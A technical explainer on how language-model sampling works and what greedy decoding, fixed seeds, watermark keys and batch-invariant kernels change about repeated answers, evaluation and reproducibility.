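# What is lost when a language model's sampling randomness is removed, seeded or keyed

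## How a language model draws its words, and what a seed or a key replaces

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes how probable each possible next word is, uses a random number to choose one, and adds that word to the text. It repeats these steps until the answer ends. Because of the random number, the same question can get a different answer each time.

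Developers often replace that random number. To score a model on a benchmark, they may have the program always take the most probable word. To repeat a run exactly, they start the random number generator from a fixed value, called a seed. To make a model's text recognisable later, they compute the numbers from a secret key, which leaves a faint statistical mark, called a watermark, in the choice of words. Google does this in its Gemini assistant, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. None of these changes alters the model itself, but they change what people can learn by questioning it. Anyone who looks at one answer at a time will mostly miss the difference.

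### From probabilities to words

A language model generates text from tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT models have about 100,000 of them, according to Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). At every step the model assigns a probability to each token, and the list of these probabilities is the next-token distribution.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that takes a prompt and the tokens so far and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Under this definition, the same text always produces the same probabilities, although on real hardware they vary slightly because of floating-point rounding. Chance enters only when the sampler, a small separate piece of software, picks one token according to those probabilities.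 The answer is complete when the sampler picks a special end token.

Suppose a prompt asks for one word to describe the sky, and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. An ordinary sampler then picks "overcast" six times out of ten on average.

A setting called temperature changes these odds before the draw. The model's raw output is a score u_v for each token v, and Zhao, Li and Wang (2024), in *Permute-and-Flip*, give the usual conversion into probabilities, with T for the temperature:

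p_v = exp(u_v / T) / Σ_w exp(u_w / T)

If 0.6 and 0.4 are the probabilities at T = 1, "overcast" rises to 0.69 at T = 0.5 and to 0.98 at T = 0.1, and falls to 0.55 at T = 2. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so "temperature zero" is shorthand for a different rule, greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token.

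### No randomness, a seed or a key

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so the answer to the question about the sky is always "overcast". A reader of the answers can't tell whether the model gave "overcast" a probability of 60% or 99%. Of the three replacements, only this one changes the probabilities for a single answer, since the chance of "grey" falls from 40% to zero.

A seeded generator keeps the draw but fixes its outcome in advance. Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a long list of random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same list. The sampler uses the list in order, taking one entry (or one batch of entries) per token, regardless of the text. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt and the model can therefore repeat the answer, or change the seed to get a different one.

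A keyed function ties the numbers to the text instead of to a place in a list. In Aaronson's scheme, which he developed while working at OpenAI, the sampler feeds a secret key and the last few tokens, called the context, into a pseudorandom function and uses the output in place of fresh random numbers. In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, the context is four tokens long. Somebody who has the key and the text can later recompute every number, without the prompt or the model, and test whether the words match the numbers more closely than chance would explain. In a later essay, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes the method as replacing part of the entropy, or unpredictability, of a model that runs at nonzero temperature. A key has no effect at temperature zero because there is no random draw for it to influence.

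Providers could in principle use a new key for every answer, which would avoid many of the problems discussed below. But someone checking a text would not know which key was used and would have to try them all. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one key gives a false alarm with probability p₀, then M keys give at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^M. With p₀ = 1% and a hundred keys, that is 63%. Providers therefore have a strong reason to use one key, or a few, for a great many answers.

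### Gumbel-max sampling

The sampler still needs a rule for turning numbers into a token. The best-known rule among keyed samplers is Gumbel-max sampling. It gives each candidate token v a number R_v, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and chooses the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v).

In the sky example, the exponents are 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for "overcast" and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for "grey". If R_v is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.3 for "grey", the scores are 0.5^1.67 ≈ 0.31 and 0.3^2.5 ≈ 0.05, and the sampler picks "overcast". If the values are 0.4 and 0.9, the scores are about 0.22 and 0.77, and it picks "grey". Because R_v is below 1, a larger exponent lowers the score more, so an improbable token needs a high R_v to be chosen.

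The rule is useful because it picks v with probability exactly p_v. We can check this with two tokens. "Overcast" is picked when R_grey^2.5 is smaller than R_overcast^1.67, that is, when R_grey is smaller than R_overcast^(2/3). For a given R_overcast, this happens with probability R_overcast^(2/3). The average of that probability as R_overcast ranges uniformly from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, which is p_overcast.

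*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, gives the proof for any number of tokens. The quantity −ln R_v behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate 1. Dividing it by p_v gives a waiting time at rate p_v, and the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) has the shortest wait. For such waiting times, the chance that v comes first is its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so that share is p_v. The rule's name comes from an equivalent form, in which the sampler adds Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln R_v), to ln p_v and picks the token with the largest sum.

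Inverse transform sampling is the main alternative, and it needs only one number per token. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, so that "overcast" covers the stretch up to 0.6 and "grey" the rest, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. A draw of 0.35 gives "overcast", and 0.8 gives "grey". Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) built watermarks on both rules in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. In their keyed version of inverse transform sampling, the key also shuffles the order of the tokens. They found the Gumbel type, which they call exponential minimum sampling, easier to detect.

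Neither rule adds any randomness of its own, so once the random numbers are fixed, the token is too. *Mark My Words* (2023), a comparison of watermarks, lists both among the rules that always give the same result for a given key and prompt.

### One answer and several answers

If we ask the model the question about the sky twice, with fresh random numbers each time, the two answers are independent. Both are "overcast" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are "grey" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. Ten independent answers all agree only 0.6% of the time.

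With one key, however, repeating the prompt repeats the answer word for word. The first token has the same context both times, so the function returns the same numbers and the sampler picks the same token. In a longer answer that token becomes part of the next context, so the next token is the same too, and so on. If the key is picked at random, a single answer still follows the model's distribution, and somebody who asks once gets "overcast" with probability 0.6.

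| Where the numbers come from | One answer is "overcast" | Two answers agree | Ten answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers | 60% | 52% | 0.6% |
| Nowhere (greedy decoding) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A new random seed for each answer | 60% | 52% | 0.6% |
| One seed for all answers | 60%, over random seeds | 100% | 100% |
| One key and one context | 60%, over random keys | 100% | 100% |

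This kind of dependence, which comes from using the same random numbers more than once, is called coupling. It limits what a user can learn by repeating a question. Out of ten independent answers, between four and eight will be "overcast" about nine times in ten, and a thousand answers are enough to estimate the 60% to within a few points. Under one key, either all ten answers are "overcast" or none are, and a thousand answers give no more information than the first. The model still assigns "overcast" a 60% probability, but the user cannot discover this by asking again.

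A seed that never changes does the same damage as a fixed watermark key. A user who controls the seed can undo this by picking a new one for each answer, but can't change the watermark key, because the provider controls it.

Such collisions occur whenever a user repeats a question, because the same context comes back each time. They would be rare if contexts came up at random, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 contexts of four tokens.

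### Two meanings of "distortion-free"

Papers on watermarks describe many of these schemes as "distortion-free", but the term has had more than one definition. Dathathri and colleagues complain of the confusion and rank the definitions from weak to strong. Two of them matter most for understanding what is lost when a key replaces random sampling.

A scheme is distortion-free per answer if, averaged over keys, one complete answer has exactly the distribution it would have without the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues use "distortion-free" in this sense. A scheme is distortion-free per request if all the answers to one request have the same joint distribution as independent answers drawn without the key. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for K answers y₁ to y_K to a prompt: their joint probability, over the randomness of the key, must equal the product p(y₁) × … × p(y_K).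 The sky example is distortion-free per answer but not per request, because the probability that two answers are both "overcast" is 0.6 under a shared key and would be 0.36 if they were independent.

A property weaker than both concerns only a single token. Gumbel-max sampling has it by the proof above, but a whole answer can still be sampled incorrectly if the same context appears twice in it, because the function then produces the same numbers and the sampler tends to repeat the word. The usual fix is to keep a list of the contexts already used in the answer and switch to fresh random numbers when one recurs. Sander and colleagues leave this fix out of most of their tests, on the grounds that contexts of three or more tokens seldom recur.

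This in-between case explains why researchers disagree about whether Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Kuditipudi and colleagues say it is not, and point to prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies, where repeated contexts clearly bias the output. Wu and colleagues call it the first distortion-free watermark, but the version they describe includes a list of used contexts. Both claims are correct for the version each group has in mind.

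The per-answer guarantee is enough for a person who asks a question once, and for an average score over many different questions, each asked once. It does not cover anyone who reads several answers to the same question. Providers have nonetheless adopted this guarantee. Guo and colleagues find that deployed configurations guarantee the correct joint distribution only for K = 1. Dathathri and colleagues deliberately chose the single-answer level for Google's watermark, and report that it loses some diversity between answers. They note that a stronger setting makes the watermark harder to detect and requires more computation.

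### What the cryptography promises

Aaronson said in a 2022 talk that users could not detect the switch to keyed numbers, provided they could not tell pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones. How this fits with getting ten identical answers depends on what a pseudorandom function is supposed to imitate.

In the formal definition given by Christ and colleagues, a tester can send inputs to a sealed box and read the outputs. The box contains either the keyed function, with a key unknown to the tester, or a truly random function. The keyed function is pseudorandom if every efficient tester answers "keyed" with almost the same probability in both cases, so that the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows. Cryptographers know how to build such functions from standard assumptions.

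A truly random function always returns the same output for the same input. It is like an enormous table of fair dice rolls, filled in once, where anyone who looks up the same row twice reads the same roll. The keyed function imitates this table, repeats included, so its outputs can stand in for fresh random numbers only if no input occurs twice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) rely on this step in their proofs in the full version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. If nobody queries the random function twice on the same input, every output is an independent random value. A keyed sampler that meets the same context in two answers breaks this condition, and a stronger cipher would not fix the problem.

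Another, smaller gap between theory and practice is that the proofs for cryptographic functions do not extend to the hash in *TextSeal*. This hash multiplies the token numbers and the key by large primes, adds the products and mixes the bits. It is quick and spreads its outputs evenly.

Christ and colleagues formalize the stronger requirement as undetectability. The tester now has access to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The tester may send as many prompts as an efficient program can, choose each one based on earlier answers, and repeat prompts. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage. Gumbel-max sampling with one key does not meet this definition. A tester who asks about the sky ten times and reports "watermark" if all the answers match will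 always detect the watermark when it is present, and will wrongly report one in 0.6% of cases when it is absent.

A scheme that passes this test has, for practical purposes, the per-request property. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that an undetectable watermark preserves every measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently, because any measure that shifted could be used to detect the watermark. This includes measures across many answers, such as the share of "overcast" in a hundred answers.

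Christ and colleagues also show how to build one. The sampler begins each answer with real random numbers and keeps a running total of how surprising its choices were. Each token adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the token's probability, such as 0.74 bits for "overcast" or 1.32 for "grey". When the total passes a threshold set by the key length, the sampler switches to the keyed function, which takes as input the opening of the answer and the position of each later token. An opening that adds up to a hundred bits will practically never come up again, so neither will the inputs. The detector can read the opening from the text, so it needs no record of past answers.

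Christ and colleagues' result is compatible with a theorem of Wu and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem shows that no watermark can preserve the distribution over several answers when keys recur, and Wu and colleagues add that recurrence is inevitable. They list Christ and colleagues' scheme as one that feeds only the token's position into the function. That describes the paper's warm-up version, which Christ and colleagues offer as safe for a single response. The full construction adds the random opening so that inputs do not recur.

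One drawback is that, at one bit per token, a hundred-bit threshold leaves the first hundred tokens unmarked, and the one-word answer about the sky never reaches the keyed stage. Christ and colleagues prove that some such limit is unavoidable, because an answer produced with little randomness comes up so often that any change to its probability would be noticeable. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that editing the stretch of text that supplies the input also spoils the mark in what follows. Their own method uses a long fixed list of random numbers and starts each answer at a random place in it. Several answers then look independent together as long as they use no part of the list twice. A longer list makes reuse rarer but detection slower. Christ and colleagues object that someone who collects enough responses can still notice correlations between them.

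### Who relies on independent answers

Many common methods ask a model the same question several times. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program collects several solutions to a problem and returns the most common answer. This helps because errors in different solutions are partly unrelated, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones agree. If all the solutions are identical, the vote is no better than a single solution. Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest, so it also gains nothing from identical candidates. Guo and colleagues list both methods, along with uncertainty estimates, among those that assume independent draws.

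Drawing several answers with the same random numbers wastes effort, and it can also make an uncertainty estimate too low. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method draws ten answers, groups those that mean the same and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, with a wide spread taken as a warning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the measure scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.69 for a simpler measure that ignores meaning. If all ten answers share their random numbers, they can all come out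 as G12D. The spread is then zero, so the measured uncertainty is at its lowest even though another key would have changed the answer.

Safety testing relies on repetition to catch rare events. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability 1%. A tester who draws a hundred independent answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. If the tester uses the same seed or key for all hundred, that chance is 1%, the same as for a single answer. In the other 99% of cases, the tester sees a hundred harmless answers and greatly overestimates the model's safety.

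## Making the same prompt return the same text

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers vary. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

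All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth and stopped just before his birthplace. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 distinct texts therefore result from later differences. The lab then changed the order in which the software adds numbers, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Why temperature zero still varies

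Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in many random orders, and got 102 different results.

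Language models usually run in BF16, a number format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. Each token takes billions of additions, so changing their order shifts the final probabilities slightly.

Many people attributed the change of order to the timing of parallel work. A graphics processor (GPU) runs calculations on many cores at once, and if each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order differs from run to run. Yuan, Li and colleagues give this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had believed it too, in a note on the lab's post with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

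Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is incomplete. Some GPU programs add numbers in order of arrival, but the ones that compute a model's next-token distribution typically don't. They usually have enough separate sums to give each core its own, and when several cores share a sum, the program combines their parts in a fixed order. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time.

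The order changes because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, since this is much faster than taking them one by one. With a large batch, the programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, can have each core compute whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. When the lab ran a matrix multiplication on one row alone, and then on the same row together with 2,047 others, the results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million.

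The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would return the same answers, but to any one user the answers vary unpredictably. This also happens on servers with other kinds of processor.

A small shift in the probabilities changes the text only if the two leading candidates are close. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the rest of the two answers can be completely different.

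### Fixing the order of addition

A computation is batch-invariant if its results for a prompt do not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Most operations in a language model already have this property because they treat each number separately. The lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that contain long sums.

Normalization is the simplest. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and rescales the list to a standard size:

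y_i = w_i · x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where the w_i are weights learned in training. The sum of squares is the only part where order matters. A batch-invariant kernel gives each token's list to one core, which computes the whole sum, even if this leaves other cores idle. The lab accepts the waste because small batches run quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication takes up much of a model's computing time, and each number in the result is a sum of products. A kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. Small batches produce too few tiles to occupy every core, so ordinary kernels split individual sums across cores. They may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in its own order. The lab instead uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. This is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, with the largest losses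 at very small batch sizes.

Attention, the step in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest step to make batch-invariant. The server keeps intermediate results for those tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. For each new token, it computes a weighted sum over the cache.

A server may process a long text all at once or in portions, and this can change the result because some kernels add up the cached tokens separately from the new ones. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 arrive together, it uses only four. The different grouping changes the rounding. The lab avoids this by writing the new tokens into the cache before the sum begins, so the kernel always works on one continuous list.

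The other difficulty is that a sum over a long text is slow on a single core, even when the server has only one request. Kernels therefore split the sum into pieces, usually basing the number on how many cores are free. At different times, the same text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

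The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by requesting 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each from one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code.

### Matching the sampler and the trainer

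Exact repeatability also helps with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's good answers and adjusts the model to make them more probable. One program, the sampler, writes the answers, and another, the trainer, adjusts the model. The basic method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities to the same text, but they add numbers in different orders, so their probabilities differ slightly.

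When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems, this small mismatch made the reward collapse at around step 318. The lab prevented the collapse either by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, a standard correction, or by making the sampler and the trainer agree to the last bit. With the correction, the gap between their distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical) stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. With exact matching it was always zero. Both runs trained smoothly, so the experiment shows that exact matching works, but not that it is necessary.

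*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With standard software, the model's average reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When sampler and trainer matched exactly, the reward rose to 0.84. The matched sampler still drew its tokens at random, because reinforcement learning needs varied answers to compare. Matching only ensures that both programs compute the same probability for each answer.

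### How hardware and number formats move scores

Laboratories differ in more than batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers ran each set-up in three number formats: BF16; FP16, which is somewhat more precise; and FP32, which is far more precise but uses twice the memory.

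The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's score across the 12 set-ups on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

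The highest figure, 9.15 points, is large partly because the test has few problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points amounts to almost three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The texts varied much more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the model's answers on MATH500 differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of its AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, which makes it very hard to measure whether a new method shortens reasoning.

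Rounding affects reasoning models most because their long answers give it more chances to change a word, and because their two most likely next words are often almost equally probable.

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Because FP32 doubles memory use and running time, they built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision only makes a changed word less likely, whereas batch-invariant kernels prevent any change caused by the batch. These kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes ReproFuse, which also removes differences between GPU types by using only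 arithmetic operations whose rounding follows a common standard on every chip.

Yuan and colleagues prefer that researchers with enough computing power use random sampling, with many runs and error bars. Averages over many runs vary less than a single greedy score. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation across six set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points for the average of 16 sampled runs and 0.4 for the average of 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this remaining spread to numerical precision. However, chance alone can give an average of 16 runs on 30 problems a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, and the 16-run average still had a standard deviation of 1.2 in FP32. Rounding may therefore do little more than produce a new random sample where a run should have repeated an earlier one.

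### What seeds promised

Most people use language models through a provider's interface and cannot change the kernels. *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a partial substitute that OpenAI offered them in November 2023. Developers could send a seed with each request and expect mostly the same answer if the seed, prompt and other settings stayed the same. Each answer came with a code, called the system_fingerprint, that identified the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. If the code changed between two requests, something had changed on OpenAI's side.

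OpenAI never guaranteed identical answers. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns in *Reproducible output* that answers often vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer answers vary more. Changes in server load would explain this, because they change the batch size, which can shift the probabilities. The seed fixes only the random numbers, and the fingerprint only identifies the configuration.

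By late 2026 these controls were disappearing. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the interface that introduced them, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages their use and may remove them. Users on OpenAI's forum complain that its newer interface, Responses, has no seed at all. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. Users of these two models therefore can't request greedy decoding.

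Google still offers a seed for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises a "best effort" to return the same response and says that responses can still vary slightly at temperature zero. None of the three companies guarantees the same text twice, so anyone who needs identical text has to run an open-weight model on suitable software.

### What vLLM and SGLang ship

vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, and both now have a deterministic mode based on batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's came out within weeks of the Thinking Machines post. In tests that LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports, 50 trials of one prompt gave up to 18 different texts in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average.

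SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. It uses Gumbel-max sampling and computes the noise from the seed with a hash function. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that a user who wants several different answers must send a different seed with each request. Otherwise the program uses 42 every time, and asking the same question ten times at temperature 1 returns ten copies of one answer.

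vLLM's mode is still in beta. Early on, Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried its first version on several small models and found that none of them were batch-invariant on their machines. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now lists more than thirty models on which the developers have verified the mode, and it supports recent GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

Speed remains the main drawback. Xin and colleagues tested both programs in 2026 on two larger models, each spread over four GPUs. The deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal ones, because they use a single conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary because the software chooses among them according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that this choice depends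 on and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the normal mode. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size, so that ordinary kernels always divide the work in the same way.

Xin and colleagues also found that answers from SGLang's seeded sampling stayed the same as long as every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. When one other request used greedy decoding or another sampling setting, the seeded answers changed in all 20 test cases.

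### What repeatability gives up

Besides slowing the model down, batch invariance removes the accidental variation that users see at temperature zero. This variation has little effect on average scores. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding and SGLang's normal mode. The wording changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and the overall score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The effect is also small in safety tests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* estimates that batching truly changed a model's behaviour in 0.16% of cases. In a retest of 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again in vLLM's normal mode and none did in the batch-invariant mode.

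The accidental variation between greedy runs is a poor guide to how likely a model's other answers are. In the sky example, a rounding error of a few points cannot put "grey" (40%) ahead of "overcast" (60%), so "grey" would not appear even in a thousand greedy runs.

When two words are nearly tied, the frequencies are misleading in a different way. Rounding could change Feynman's birthplace from "Queens" to "New York City" only because the model gave the two continuations similar probabilities. Ordinary sampling would have produced both often, but the greedy runs produced them in a ratio of 992 to 8. That ratio depended on how often the server happened to use a batch size that changed the choice, so the same model could have given a very different ratio under different traffic.

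Batch invariance does not reduce the variety from sampling, as long as each request has a new random seed. An outsider with the same model, software and hardware could also regenerate an answer from its seed to check a provider's output. The common objection that determinism harms evaluation applies to greedy decoding and reused seeds, not to batch invariance.

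## Scoring a model on its single most likely answer

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues make this objection at length in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a reply to the Thinking Machines post. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, so collecting one greedy answer per question misrepresents it and hides both what the model can do and what can go wrong. The general point is sound, but their experiments are weaker support for it, because they mostly measure the benefit of extra attempts and some of the published numbers come from simulations.

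### Three kinds of stability

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three properties that people tend to group together as "reproducibility". Bitwise reproducibility means the same prompt returns exactly the same text. Distributional reproducibility means repeated tests with the same sampling settings give the same success and error rates, within statistical error, even though the texts differ. Semantic stability means slightly rewording a prompt does not change the meaning of the answer.

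A system can have one of these without the others. In the sky example, greedy decoding on exact software is bitwise reproducible but doesn't show the 40% probability of "grey". Sampling with fresh random numbers gives a different sequence of answers each time, but at the same 60% rate. A greedy model that always answers "overcast" to one wording of the question and "clear" to another is bitwise reproducible but not semantically stable.

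### Why the greedy answer can be untypical

Taking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model begins its solution to a word problem with "Since" (probability 0.6) or "First" (0.4). After "Since", it reaches the answer 15 with probability 0.4, and 12 and 10 with probability 0.3 each. After "First", it reaches 12 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1.

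Greedy decoding starts with "Since" and ends at 15. Over both openings, however, 15 has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, while 12 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. If each route is a single text, the greedy text, with probability 0.24, is also less probable than the text that goes from "First" to 12, with probability 0.36.

Two common measures need several answers to the same question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark reports the average over its questions. In practice, a tester draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and works out what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one of them:

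pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The other measure is the accuracy of majority voting. In the example, the measures come out very differently depending on which answer is correct.

| Measure | If 12 is correct | If 15 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0% | 100% |
| One random answer | 54% | 28% |
| At least one of ten random answers (pass@10) | over 99.9% | 96% |
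| Majority vote over very many answers | 100% | 0% |

One greedy answer is not enough to calculate any of the last three rows, because it does not determine p. In the right-hand column, ten answers nearly always include a correct one, but a user who took the most common answer would be wrong. Pass@k therefore measures useful ability only where something can pick out the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

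### What the experiments compare

Joshi and colleagues compare greedy decoding with sampling, usually at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Top-p 0.9 limits sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 90%. The table lists their main comparisons. The second and third concern abilities that researchers call emergent because they seem to appear only once models are large enough.

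| Task | Models | Greedy answer compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying reworded sentences | 17 | Most common of 10 answers | GPT-4o keeps 75–84% of its accuracy with greedy decoding, 87–93% with voting |
| Labelling sentiment and sarcasm from a few examples | 12 | Most common of 16 | Voting scores 8–22 points higher for most models |
| Summarising news to detailed instructions | 8 | Best of 8, chosen with the test's own scores | LLaMA-3 succeeds on 48% with greedy decoding, 64% with selection |
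| Reasoning in several steps | 3 | Any of 16 correct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill rises from 67% to 82% |
| Resisting harmful requests | 7 | Any of 8 harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill's harmful rate rises from 3% to 28% |

The last two rows are illustrations, not firm measurements. The reasoning table's caption refers to "simulated values", and the safety table's caption describes the pattern "in our simulations". In the October 2026 version of the paper, the figure that plots accuracy against the number of votes is still labelled "Placeholder". The summary results are also inconsistent, with gains for LLaMA-3 and Mixtral-8×22B of 10 to 13 points in the text but 16 and 19 in the table.

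The classification test does handle wording properly. The researchers took four tasks from GLUE, an older language benchmark, and reworded the sentences by paraphrasing them, swapping synonyms or tenses, and having a model write versions meant to confuse a classifier. They divided the accuracy on the reworded sentences by the accuracy on the originals. Both decoding methods received the same rewordings, so different prompts cannot explain the gap. But the result counts against the claim that greedy decoding hides fragility, since the greedy scores fell further than the voted ones. A tester using greedy decoding would have seen the problem with reworded prompts but missed it with only one wording.

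The large gains from voting on these tasks are also puzzling. If the whole answer is one letter, a vote over many answers converges on the most probable letter, which greedy decoding picks directly. The two can differ widely only if the model writes some text before the label or can word the same label in several ways. The same applies to the sentiment and sarcasm test, which used Google reviews and Reddit comments and put four or eight labelled examples in each prompt. There, voting helped most when a model was moderately uncertain. LLaMA-3 70B gained at most about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm, while the smaller LLaMA-2 13B gained 15 and 18. These gains do not show that a model loses an ability under greedy decoding.

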